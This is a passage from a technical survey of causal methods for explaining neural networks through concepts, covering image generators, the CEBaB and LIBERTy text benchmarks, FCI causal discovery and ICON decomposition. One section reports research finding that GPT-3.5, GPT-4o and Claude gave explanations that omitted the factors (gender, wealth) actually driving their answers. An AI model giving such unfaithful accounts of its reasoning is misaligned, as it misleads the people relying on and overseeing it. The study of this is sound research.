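In the CaCE equations, a shared source of randomness sets all the concepts. The intervention then overwrites one of them, and the others keep their values. Even if age influences hair colour, setting the age leaves the hair colour unchanged. The CaCE is therefore a direct effect, relative to the other concepts on the list.

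The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail for mutually exclusive concepts. If "day" and "night" are separate concepts, adding "night" to a daytime scene without removing "day" requires an image that shows both. Merging the two into one concept with several values solves this case, and the definition extends to such concepts by comparing pairs of values. Merging helps less when one concept contains another, as with "bicycle" and "wheel".

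Goyal and colleagues tested several estimates on images where they could carry out the intervention exactly. In one dataset, the network classifies a single bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is whether the bar is red or green. In another, they pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and the concept is the object's presence. They varied how often the concept occurred in each class to produce networks that relied on it to different degrees.

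Their own estimates use a conditional variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a short code. Its decoder builds an image from a code, a class label and a concept value. The decoder alone can produce pairs of artificial images that share a code but differ in the concept. With the encoder, the method can also start from a real image and compare it with a generated version in which the concept has changed.

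One baseline involves no intervention and subtracts the average output on images without the concept from the average output on images with it. The other is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018. It finds a direction for the concept inside the network and reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises a class's score.

| Concept frequency in the two classes | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | No intervention | TCAV |
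|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The network in the first row ignores colour, but 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. A network that recognises orientation perfectly therefore answers "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, which accounts for almost all of the 0.21 in the comparison without intervention. TCAV scores are shares of images, so they are on a different scale from the other columns, but a score of 0.76 for a colour that the network ignores is still misleading.

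The decoder's estimates are within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. The version that starts from real images estimates the two largest effects at only about half their true size, and the effect of 0.39 at about a tenth. This is a serious drawback, because only this version can explain the output for a particular image. On coloured handwritten digits, however, both versions were accurate to within 0.005.

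Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to tell men from women in celebrity portraits, with blonde hair as the concept. The true effect was unknown, so they used a second image generator, StarGAN, as the reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the estimates were 0.585 for the decoder, 0.513 with the encoder and 0.523 for StarGAN. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a known effect, because both generators can change features that accompany blonde hair along with the hair itself.

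They propose two checks for such cases. The class itself should have a large effect, and a random label unrelated to the image should have an effect close to zero. On the coloured digits, the effect of the class was about 0.15, against a maximum of 0.2, and the effect of the random label was 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but one that passes both may still give wrong answers for other concepts.

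### A causal model over the concepts

A framework by Bjøru and colleagues (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, accepted December 2025) lets a change in one concept alter others. It combines the trained model f, the generator α, and a structural causal model M over the concepts into one causal model that runs from the noise terms in M to the concepts, the image and the output.

The framework assumes that the leftover factors W are independent of the concepts Z. This assumption fails if, for example, age is a concept but under-eye bags are part of W, because ageing tends to produce under-eye bags. The method holds W fixed, so it does not add them when it makes a person older. The generated image would then show only part of what ageing does, and the estimated effect of age would be wrong.

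Explanations in this framework are probabilities of sufficiency. For an image x with output ŷ, this is the probability that the output would have been ŷ′ if a concept Zᵢ had had the value z′:

$$P\big(\hat Y_{do(Z_i=z')}=\hat y'\mid x,\hat y\big)=\sum_{d}P\big(D_{do(Z_i=z')}=d\mid z\big)\;\mathbf 1\big[f(\alpha(z',d,r,w))=\hat y'\big]$$

Here D stands for the concepts that Zᵢ influences, directly or indirectly, and r for the values of the remaining concepts, which stay the same. The first factor is the probability under M that the influenced concepts would have taken the values d, given everything the original image shows. The second factor is 1 if the model returns ŷ′ for the corresponding generated image, and 0 otherwise.

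Bjøru and colleagues applied the framework to two networks trained on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes. One network predicts whether a person is young and the other whether the person is attractive. The researchers used an algorithm to search for dependent concepts and a language model to set the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but the researchers considered this correlation spurious and made the two independent in the graph.

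One of their examples is a portrait of a woman whom the first network labels young. In the graph, age influences grey hair and glasses, so there are four versions of her as an old woman: with grey hair, with glasses, with both and with neither. The network labels her old in every version except the last, where it still labels her young. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair or glasses if she had been old.

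This probability comes from M. Sixteen rules could determine grey hair from age and gender, and Bjøru and colleagues give five of them a non-zero probability. The most probable rule, at 77.4%, is that the person never has grey hair. The rules under which a woman has grey hair only when she is old have a combined probability of 7.4%. Including glasses raises the probability to 12.1%. If the concepts were independent, ageing would cause neither grey hair nor glasses, and the probability would be 0.

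For a group, such as the people whom the network labels young, the method averages over portraits to find the probability that one change would make the label "old".

| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

The overall figure for grey hair combines very different results for men (0.580) and women (0.181). The figure was higher still for men with glasses (0.814), but there were only 43 of them. A developer could use this breakdown to look for bias, since the same change of hair colour reverses the label about three times as often for men as for women.

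In the makeup example from the first section, the probability was 0.410 with the causal graph and 0.353 when only the makeup changed. The nose probably accounts for much of the gap, because adding a pointy nose alone reverses the label for 35.0% of the young women labelled not attractive who lack one. Every set of equations compatible with the graph and the data gives a probability between 0.401 and 0.442. Since 0.353 is below that range, the choice of graph matters more here than the choice of equations.

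### Arched eyebrows and TCAV

Bjøru and colleagues compared their scores with TCAV for people whom the second network labelled not attractive. The sufficiency scores cover only the young people in this group, while the TCAV scores cover all ages. The two methods give almost opposite results for arched eyebrows.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
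| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

According to TCAV, adding arched eyebrows moves nearly every portrait towards "attractive", but the sufficiency scores indicate that adding them hardly ever changes the label and that removing them changes it more often. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picks up concepts correlated with arched eyebrows, whereas the images they generated change only the eyebrows.

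The two scores differ partly because they measure different things. A step that slightly raises the classifier's score for every portrait gives a TCAV score of 1 but a probability of sufficiency of 0 if no portrait crosses the boundary between the labels. This can explain the contrast for adding arched eyebrows, but not for removing them from men, where 21.4% of the portraits cross the boundary even though the TCAV score indicates that removal almost never moves a portrait toward it. Confounding could explain that difference, but so could the wider age range behind the TCAV scores or unintended changes by the image generator.

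### Total effects and the choice of vocabulary

Bjøru and colleagues argue that explanations should use total effects because direct effects depend on the vocabulary, the list of concepts the researcher includes. They compare three graphs for a network that predicts age. In the first, age is the only concept, so its whole effect on the image is direct. In the second, part of the effect passes through grey hair and glasses. In the third, the vocabulary includes every visible feature through which age affects a portrait, so no direct effect remains.

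Suppose that making a face old raises a network's score for "old" by 0.5, with 0.2 coming from grey hair, 0.1 from glasses and 0.2 from wrinkles.

| Vocabulary | Direct effect of age | Total effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Age, grey hair, glasses | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Age, grey hair, glasses, wrinkles | 0 | 0.5 |

Intervening on each concept separately, as if the concepts were independent, gives the middle column. The total effect is also more stable than the causal Shapley values of the previous section, which changed when a copy of a variable was added to the graph.

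The argument assumes that the added concepts lie on paths from age to the image and that the meaning of "age" stays the same. Replacing total cholesterol with HDL and LDL is different because it splits the cause itself and shows that "raise total cholesterol" covered several interventions. The third graph also fails if "young" means "looks young", because the visible features would then make up youth instead of being effects of it, and there would be no causal effect to divide.

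It also assumes that the model of the concepts and the generator together produce the same images of old faces under every vocabulary. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a generator trained with age as its only concept may add grey hair by itself, whereas training it with both concepts encourages it to vary them separately. In the second case, the model of the concepts has to add exactly the grey hair that the generator leaves out. If wrinkles are among the leftover factors and stay fixed, the estimated total effect in the second row falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The estimate can therefore depend on the vocabulary even if the true total effect does not.

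Direct effects remain useful for a narrower purpose. A developer may want to know whether a network responds to makeup when the nose and eyebrows look the same, and the total effect does not show that.

### The weak point of the image generator

For α, Bjøru and colleagues used StarGAN, which Goyal and colleagues had used as a reference generator. StarGAN takes a portrait and a list of desired concept values and returns an altered portrait. It has no separate input for leftover factors, so the whole original image takes the place of W. That image shows the original hair colour, glasses and makeup, so W depends on Z and the independence assumption fails.

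Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge this and instead assume that StarGAN replaces all traces of the old concept values. They checked this assumption by looking at generated portraits, which can reveal a face that still has its old hair colour but can't rule out changes too small to see, like those in adversarial examples.

StarGAN treats age as either young or old, so it may make someone near the border look younger even when the age setting is kept at "young". The network's label could then change because of this accidental adjustment and not the concept under study. A similar accidental change may explain an odd result in the attractiveness data, where adding a five o'clock shadow to young women changed the label to "attractive" in 13.9% of cases. A useful control would be to pass each portrait through StarGAN with all its concepts unchanged and count how many labels change.

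Grey hair is rare in CelebA, and Bjøru and colleagues concede that the generated images with grey hair are of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the measured effect. The 0.318 is therefore the effect of grey hair as StarGAN generates it. The generator and the classifier also learn from the same portraits. If two features nearly always occur together in those portraits, the generator may change both when it is meant to change only one, and the explanation will not show whether the classifier relies on the other. Using more concepts reduces this risk, but each added concept needs labels and a place in the causal graph.

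### Rewriting restaurant reviews

People can edit text more easily than photographs. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used this to build *CEBaB*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change one aspect of each (the food, service, ambiance or noise). An editor might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the complaint about a rude waiter, or remove any mention of the food. The resulting benchmark has 15,089 texts. Five people rated each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five people gave the whole review one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

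Changing the food in a review from negative to positive raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars, and the same change for noise raised them by 0.72. The effects were similar for BERT, a language model trained on some of the reviews to predict the stars, at 1.90 and 0.75. But changing the service raised BERT's predictions by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for people's ratings.

For a review x and its edited version x′, the concept effect is the difference between the model's outputs, f(x′) − f(x), where each output is a list of probabilities for the possible ratings. An explanation method E predicts this difference without access to x′. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual difference over the set 𝒟 of edited pairs:

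$$\text{error}(E)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in\mathcal D}\text{dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\;E(x)\big)$$

Abraham and colleagues used three distances. The cosine distance compares only the direction of the two differences, another compares only their size, and the Euclidean distance depends on both. Their main baseline replaces the edited review with another original review that has the desired aspect ratings. The errors for BERT with five-star ratings include the following.

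| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Another review with the desired ratings | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner (regression on the aspect ratings) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP (erasing the concept inside the network) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP (Shapley values for concepts) | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

No method beat the baseline on all three distances, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP were no better than chance at predicting the direction. The comparison was uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner use the desired change and predicted ratings for all four aspects, while the other three methods in the table use neither. TCAV and ConceptSHAP also had to be adapted, because neither originally predicted the effect of a change to a single text. The results still show that a sophisticated method can do worse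 than searching for a comparable review.

The edits are an imperfect reference. In 176 cases, two people made the same change to the same review, and the ratings of the two edited versions mostly differed by at most one star. One star is more than the average effect of changing what a review says about noise, although averaging over many reviews reduces this variation. The edits also measure only the direct effect of a change. Someone who had eaten better food might have written more kindly about the waiter, but the editors had to leave the rest of the review as it was.

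### A model with two variables

The benchmark fits the theory of abstraction described earlier. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats estimating a concept's effect as abstraction by a two-variable chain. For CEBaB, the detailed model contains the four aspects of the meal, the text of the review, every activation in the network and the output. To study the food, a researcher removes every variable except food quality and the network's output. This leaves a coarse model with one arrow, which describes how the output changes when food quality does.

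For a single review with everything else fixed, this model can be exact, because each value of the food concept leads to one text and one output. Across many reviews, the same change in the food concept has different effects, so a model that gives only the average effect is an approximation. CEBaB's error measure uses effects on individual reviews, so it penalises explanations that assign every review the same average effect.

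The chain does not describe the steps between the food and the output. Two networks that give the same ratings to the same reviews have the same two-variable model, even if one represents food quality in its activations and the other reacts to a list of words. Geiger and colleagues therefore class the method as a behavioural evaluation, in contrast to methods that intervene inside the network.

### Text from a known causal model

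Human editors change an existing text without rerunning the process that led to it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing the causal model before the texts. They created three datasets: interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, medical forum posts for predicting a disease, and job applicants' personal statements for predicting the applicant's quality. Each dataset has a causal graph with at least eight concepts and an equation for every concept. GPT-4o writes each text from the concept values that these equations produce.

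GPT-4o also receives a persona, such as a few facts about the writer's hobbies, and a template that sets the structure of the text. These are the leftover factors W. To create a counterfactual, the program keeps the persona, the template and all the noise terms, changes one concept, recomputes the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word, because random sampling would add variation that the program could not hold fixed. The program draws personas and templates separately from the concepts, so the independence assumption that StarGAN breaks holds here.

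Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five language models. They report an error measure like CEBaB's and also order-faithfulness, which depends only on the ranking of effects. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation and the true effects agree on which of two concept changes raises the probability of a given output more. Random guesses would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

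The best method searches for an existing text that has the new concept value and is otherwise similar, with similarity measured by a network trained on the same prediction task. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. Explanations that used a language model to edit the original text had an average error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. On CEBaB, edits by language models had done better than this kind of search.

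Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB scores partly reflect similarity to human editing. People and language models both make small changes to a text, so their counterfactuals resemble each other whether or not they reflect the process that produced the text. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also measure different effects. An edit to a CEBaB review changes one aspect, whereas a change in LIBERTy spreads to other concepts through the graph. The best editing prompt specified which concepts to keep and which to let vary, but not how far they should vary, so the language model had to estimate this.

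The same spreading complicates another finding by Toker and colleagues, that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which had no training on these datasets, react less to demographic concepts than the models trained on them. They suspect safety training is the reason. In the job applications, changing race shifted GPT-4o's output probabilities by a total of 0.417, compared with an effect of 0.636 on the label in the causal model. In the nurse interviews, however, race had a larger effect on GPT-4o (0.724) than on any of the other four models, and a larger effect than in the causal model (0.484).

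These figures also don't show that a model responds directly to race or gender. In the graph for job applications, gender affects the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. A model that doesn't use gender may therefore still change its answer when gender changes, like the lender's model in the previous section, which used occupation but not sex.

### Stated reasons and concept effects

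Language models can also explain their own answers, and concept effects can be used to check these explanations. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

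Their method assigns two numbers to each concept in a question. The causal effect is the average change in the model's answers when the concept changes. Matton and colleagues measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they diverge:

$$\text{CE}(x,Z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Z'|}\sum_{z'\in\mathcal Z'}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{z\to z'})\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

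Here 𝒵′ is the set of alternative values and x with the subscript z → z′ is the edited question. The second number, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high if the explanations mention influential concepts more often than unimportant ones.

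In one question from a test of social bias, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". The results for two of the models were as follows.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 mentions | GPT-4o effect | GPT-4o mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
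| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect, and never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect. The correlation across these three pairs is about −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model reduces noise by combining information from all the questions.

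GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question was undetermined, and its explanations cited ambiguity. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They infer that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations omit this. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when the text described him as rich, and its explanations did not mention this bias either.

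Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions from each of two datasets. Each range in brackets has a 90% probability of containing the true value, according to their statistical model.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

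The ranges overlap too much to support a ranking, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier. A single score can also mislead. GPT-3.5 has the highest score on the social bias questions, but Matton and colleagues found that its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, explanations would score a perfect 1 even if they mentioned the only influential concept 2% of the time and never mentioned the others. Each concept's effect and mention rate are more informative than the score. In one medical question, for example, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned the vital signs, whose effect was 0.07.

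GPT-4o wrote the edited questions for this study. The poor results for such edits in LIBERTy do not necessarily undermine it, because the two studies use different counterfactuals. Matton and colleagues want to know whether the genders stated in a question change the answer, not how an applicant's life would have differed with another gender, so an edit that changes only the gender is the right one. The edits must still leave every other concept unchanged, and Matton and colleagues found occasional errors in them, as well as cases in which their method could not handle correlated concepts.

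## Estimating concept effects without editing inputs

Editing an input requires a generator or a person that can change one concept and leave the rest alone. An auditor may have only a set of images, labels for some of the concepts in them, and the model's prediction for each image. Hidden causes can bias an estimate of a concept's effect from these records. As the first section noted, they can confound a labelled concept and the prediction, although they cannot confound the pixels and the prediction.

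Suppose a network answers "duck" whenever a photograph contains water, and half of the photographs do. The only labelled concept is whether the bird's feet are visible. Water often hides the feet, so they are visible in 20% of the photographs with water and 80% of those without.

| Share of "duck" answers | Feet visible | Feet hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 20% | 80% |
| Photographs with water | 100% | 100% |
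| Photographs without water | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who has only the first row finds a difference of 60 percentage points and may conclude that the network relies on feet. But painting feet into a photograph would not change any of the network's answers. The water is in the pixels but not in the list of labelled concepts, so it becomes a hidden common cause once the auditor replaces the pixels with the list. Labelling the water would solve the problem, but the auditor would first have to suspect that it matters.

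Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser call this induced unmeasured confounding in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, a 2020 preprint that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They show that it also distorts Shapley values. In their example, the prediction includes the product of two correlated concepts. When one concept has its average value, its correct Shapley value is proportional to the covariance of the two, but the calculation gives 0 if the other concept is missing from the list.

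### Finding causes despite hidden variables

Their method extends the graph from the previous section by adding the true label Y, such as a disease, as a cause of the concepts:

$$Y\to Z\to X\to \hat Y$$

Concepts may also cause one another. The auditor labels the concepts and runs an algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) on the labels and predictions, forbidding any arrow from the prediction to a concept because a prediction cannot change what is in the picture. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that may predict a symptom from a drug prescription, even though the symptom led the doctor to prescribe the drug, much like the earlier example of the fever and the disease.

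FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent, either outright or among cases that share the values of some other variables. It then uses the pattern of independence to work out edge directions. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which shows the features shared by all causal graphs compatible with that pattern, including graphs with hidden variables.

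| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | A hidden common cause links them, and the concept is not a cause |
| Z ◦→ Ŷ | The concept is a cause, or a hidden common cause links them, or both |
| No edge | They are independent, at least once some other labelled concepts are held fixed |

A concept without an edge can still affect the prediction through another labelled concept.

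A simulation shows how FCI can detect an unlabelled cause. The images contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, and triangles are more likely when a horizontal bar or a circle is present. Sani and colleagues built a classifier whose prediction depends only on the two kinds of bar, and then withheld the labels for horizontal bars. Triangles are associated with the prediction because horizontal bars influence both.

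FCI can use the circles to rule out triangles as a cause of the prediction. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles affected the prediction, circles would be associated with it too, but they aren't. The prediction can't cause triangles either, so the remaining explanation is a hidden common cause, and FCI correctly returns a double-headed arrow between triangles and the prediction. No labelled concept allows the same test for vertical bars, so FCI marks them only as a possible cause.

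An earlier version of the simulation used 5,000 images, with rectangles in place of triangles. Vertical bars and circles determined the behaviour that the network had to predict, and the researchers withheld the circles. FCI again identified the vertical bar as a possible cause and the rectangle as confounded. But the classifier was an ordinary network with an accuracy of 81%, so the researchers could not confirm that it had learned to use the right shapes. The later version uses 20,000 images and fits a logistic regression to the outputs of a shape detector, so the coefficients show which shapes matter.

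### Birds and chest X-rays

With real images, nobody knows the correct graph. Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort bird photographs into nine groups, such as sparrows, with about 87% accuracy. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which they merged into 26 because rare combinations leave too few images for reliable tests. For example, they treated grey, black and brown as one dark colour. They then drew 50 resamples from 3,538 images, ran FCI on each and counted how often FCI identified each attribute as a cause or possible cause of the prediction.

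With a threshold of 0.05 for the independence tests, the most stable attributes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The September 2023 version used a threshold of 0.00001, which requires much stronger evidence of dependence to keep an edge, and the most stable attributes then included size, eye colour and bill shape. The images, attributes and number of resamples were the same, so the choice of threshold, which has no correct value, changed which attributes the network appeared to rely on.

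The X-ray study used 120 images showing pneumonia and 119 controls. A network trained to detect pneumonia was about 75% accurate. The concepts were seven findings extracted from radiologists' reports. Over 100 resamples, the stable possible causes of the network's predictions were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Masses and nodules did not appear to matter. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because the three stable findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

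The choice of controls weakens this result. The controls' reports mentioned no findings, so all seven concepts were absent from every control. Any finding therefore marks an image as a pneumonia case, whether or not the network responds to it. Resampling does not fix this because every resample contains the same pattern. The tests also have more data on common findings than on rare ones, which may explain some of the differences in stability.

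Sani and colleagues compared their graphs with SHAP and LIME, another popular method, which approximates the network near one input with a simpler model. Both methods highlighted much of the bird's body or the lung. A graph of named concepts can distinguish the effects of a wing's shape, pattern and colour, which a highlighted region can't do because all three occupy the same pixels. However, the comparison relies on looking at selected examples, and LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, while the graph describes a whole set of images. The comparison shows that named concepts are more useful for describing what matters to the network, but not that the graph is more accurate. Sani and colleagues' example, that wing shape and pattern matter but wing colour doesn't, comes from the results that changed with the threshold.

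### Concepts as causes and as properties of the image

The assumed graph has arrows from concepts to pixels, but Sani and colleagues also describe concepts as groups of pixels or as statistical properties of them, such as the variation in brightness within a region. Such a concept is a function of the image, Z = τ(X), so any arrow between them would run from the pixels to the concept. The concept and the prediction would both depend on the image, and neither would cause the other. The correct edge between the prediction and every concept associated with it would be a double-headed arrow, with the image as the hidden common cause.

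An arrow from a concept to the prediction is informative only if the concept existed before the image, like the real shape of a wing or real fluid in a chest. The label is distinct from both the concept and the image, because a person assigns it after looking at the image. An accurate label can stand in for the concept. But if poor lighting misleads the annotator and also affects the network, the annotator's mistakes will be associated with the prediction, which creates new confounding.

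FCI also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only when the structure of the graph makes them so. Deterministic relations can break this assumption. Suppose a network responds to the size of a bird, and the labels include "large" and "long wings", which always occur together in the dataset. Once either label is known, the other gives no further information about the prediction, so FCI deletes the edges between the prediction and both labels. The graph then shows no connection between size and the prediction, even though size determines the prediction.

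Sani and colleagues rule out deterministic relations by assumption and suggest selecting concepts to avoid them. Avoiding them is harder when concepts are functions of the same pixels. For example, a ten-by-ten image with a horizontal bar always has at least ten black pixels. But leaving the pixels out of the graph avoids the most extreme case, in which the full image determines the prediction and every concept.

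A real but very weak dependence causes similar trouble. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) explains that small fluctuations in a finite sample can then reverse the result of a test, which adds false edges or gives edges the wrong direction. This may be one reason the bird results were so sensitive to the threshold.

### Using the true label to correct the concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove the part of a concept label that comes from the context of the image. They found signs of this problem in the same bird dataset by comparing how well the photograph predicted each of the 312 attribute annotations with how well the species alone did. The photograph was the better predictor for 112 attributes, and the ten with the largest gaps all concerned colour. Random variation in the annotations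 could explain such gaps, but so could lighting and surroundings. For example, an annotator recorded a green back for a pelagic cormorant, which is unusual for that species, probably because of reflections in the photograph.

The correction uses an instrumental variable, which influences the supposed cause but is independent of the confounder. In the heating example from the first section, a lottery for free fuel could serve as the instrument, because winning makes people use more heating but is unrelated to the weather. A researcher could predict each apartment's heating from the lottery results and then compare the warmth of apartments with different predicted heating. Differences in the weather would no longer bias the comparison.

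For Bahadori and Heckerman, the instrument is the true label y, in this case the species. They assume that an annotation c is the sum of the true concept, which depends on the species, and an error that depends on the context u:

$$c=f_1(y)+\varepsilon+h(u)$$

If the context and the noise ε are independent of the species, their average contribution is the same for every species:

$$\mathbb E[c\mid y]=f_1(y)+\text{constant}$$

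The procedure therefore replaces each annotation with the average for its species, trains a network to predict these averages from photographs, and trains a second model to predict the species from the predicted concepts. For an ivory gull whose back colour the annotator could not judge, the original score for "green back" was 0.5. The corrected model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06.

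In simulations, the uncorrected method's error persisted as the sample grew. The correction reduced this error and recovered the true concepts when the context and the label affected separate dimensions of the data. On the bird photographs, the correct species was among the model's top five predictions 49.3% of the time with the correction and 39.5% without it. Accuracy also fell less when the researchers discarded the concepts that the corrected model ranked least important and retrained the final predictor.

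The increase in accuracy is weak evidence that the correction removes confounding. Averaging by species puts information about the species into the concept scores, which would make the species easier to predict even if the original annotations had no contextual errors. Averaging also erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

The assumption that context is independent of species is also doubtful. Suppose forest light makes annotators wrongly record a green back in 30% of forest photographs of birds whose backs are not green. If half of the photographs of each such species come from forests, every average rises by 15 percentage points and the comparison between species is unaffected. But if 90% of one species' photographs and 10% of another's come from forests, the averages rise by 27 and 3 points, leaving a false difference of 24 points. The method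 can therefore miss errors caused by backgrounds that are correlated with the label, which are the errors an auditor looking for shortcuts most wants to find.

An instrument must also affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. In Bahadori and Heckerman's graph, however, the species affects the photograph both through the listed concepts and directly, because the list may be incomplete. They attribute as much as possible to the concepts and fit the rest afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build a model that predicts through concepts, but the data do not show that the concepts are responsible for everything attributed to them.

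### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

An auditor with access to the network's activations can ask how much of their variation each concept accounts for. A probe predicts one concept at a time from a layer's activations, and may succeed only because that concept is correlated with another one in the layer. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, reverse the question and use all the concepts together to explain the activations. The share of a layer's variance that the method assigns to each concept, plus the unexplained share σ², sums to one:

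$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1$$

The method, which they published in August 2026, first uses partial least squares. This technique finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of activations with the largest possible covariance, subtracts what they account for, and repeats on the remainder. Within each combination of concepts, the concept with the largest weight receives credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later concept only for what it adds. The true label can also receive credit, so a concept that is merely correlated with it receives little.

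Suppose two standardised concepts have a correlation of 0.6 and a layer responds only to the first. The second concept explains 36% of the layer's variance on its own, but ICON correctly attributes none of it to that concept. Now suppose the layer computes c₁ + ½c₂. About 35% of the variance is unique to c₁, 9% is unique to c₂ and the two share 57%. ICON assigns the shared part to c₁, for a total of 91%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that shared variance can't be attributed uniquely to one concept and that their rule is a convention for reducing false positives.

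They tested the method on artificial images from a known causal graph with 100 concepts. Thirteen concepts affect only the image, two affect both the image and the label, and three affect only the label. Another 60 have no effect but are correlated with one of the 15 that affect the image, and the last 22 are unrelated to anything. So 85 of the 100 have no causal path into the image, and their true importance to the network is zero. For the others, the true importance is the share of the variance in the activations H that comes from intervening on the concept z:

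$$\text{Imp}_{\text{true}}(z)=\frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb E[H\mid do(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

The researchers trained 90 networks, covering six causal scenarios, five network sizes and three random starts. They gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts, and rescaled the scores to sum to one. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so it is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for complete disagreement. The researchers compared ICON with seven other methods, including probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard statistical measures.

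| Layer | ICON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (variance each concept explains alone) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (variance each concept adds to all the others) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (variance each concept adds to all the others) |

ICON was clearly better inside the network, although its error of 0.34 means it misassigned about a third of the credit. Its main advantage was in rejecting irrelevant concepts. When an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave it grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. The errors of probes and TCAV are partly due to scale, because their scores do not measure shares of variance.

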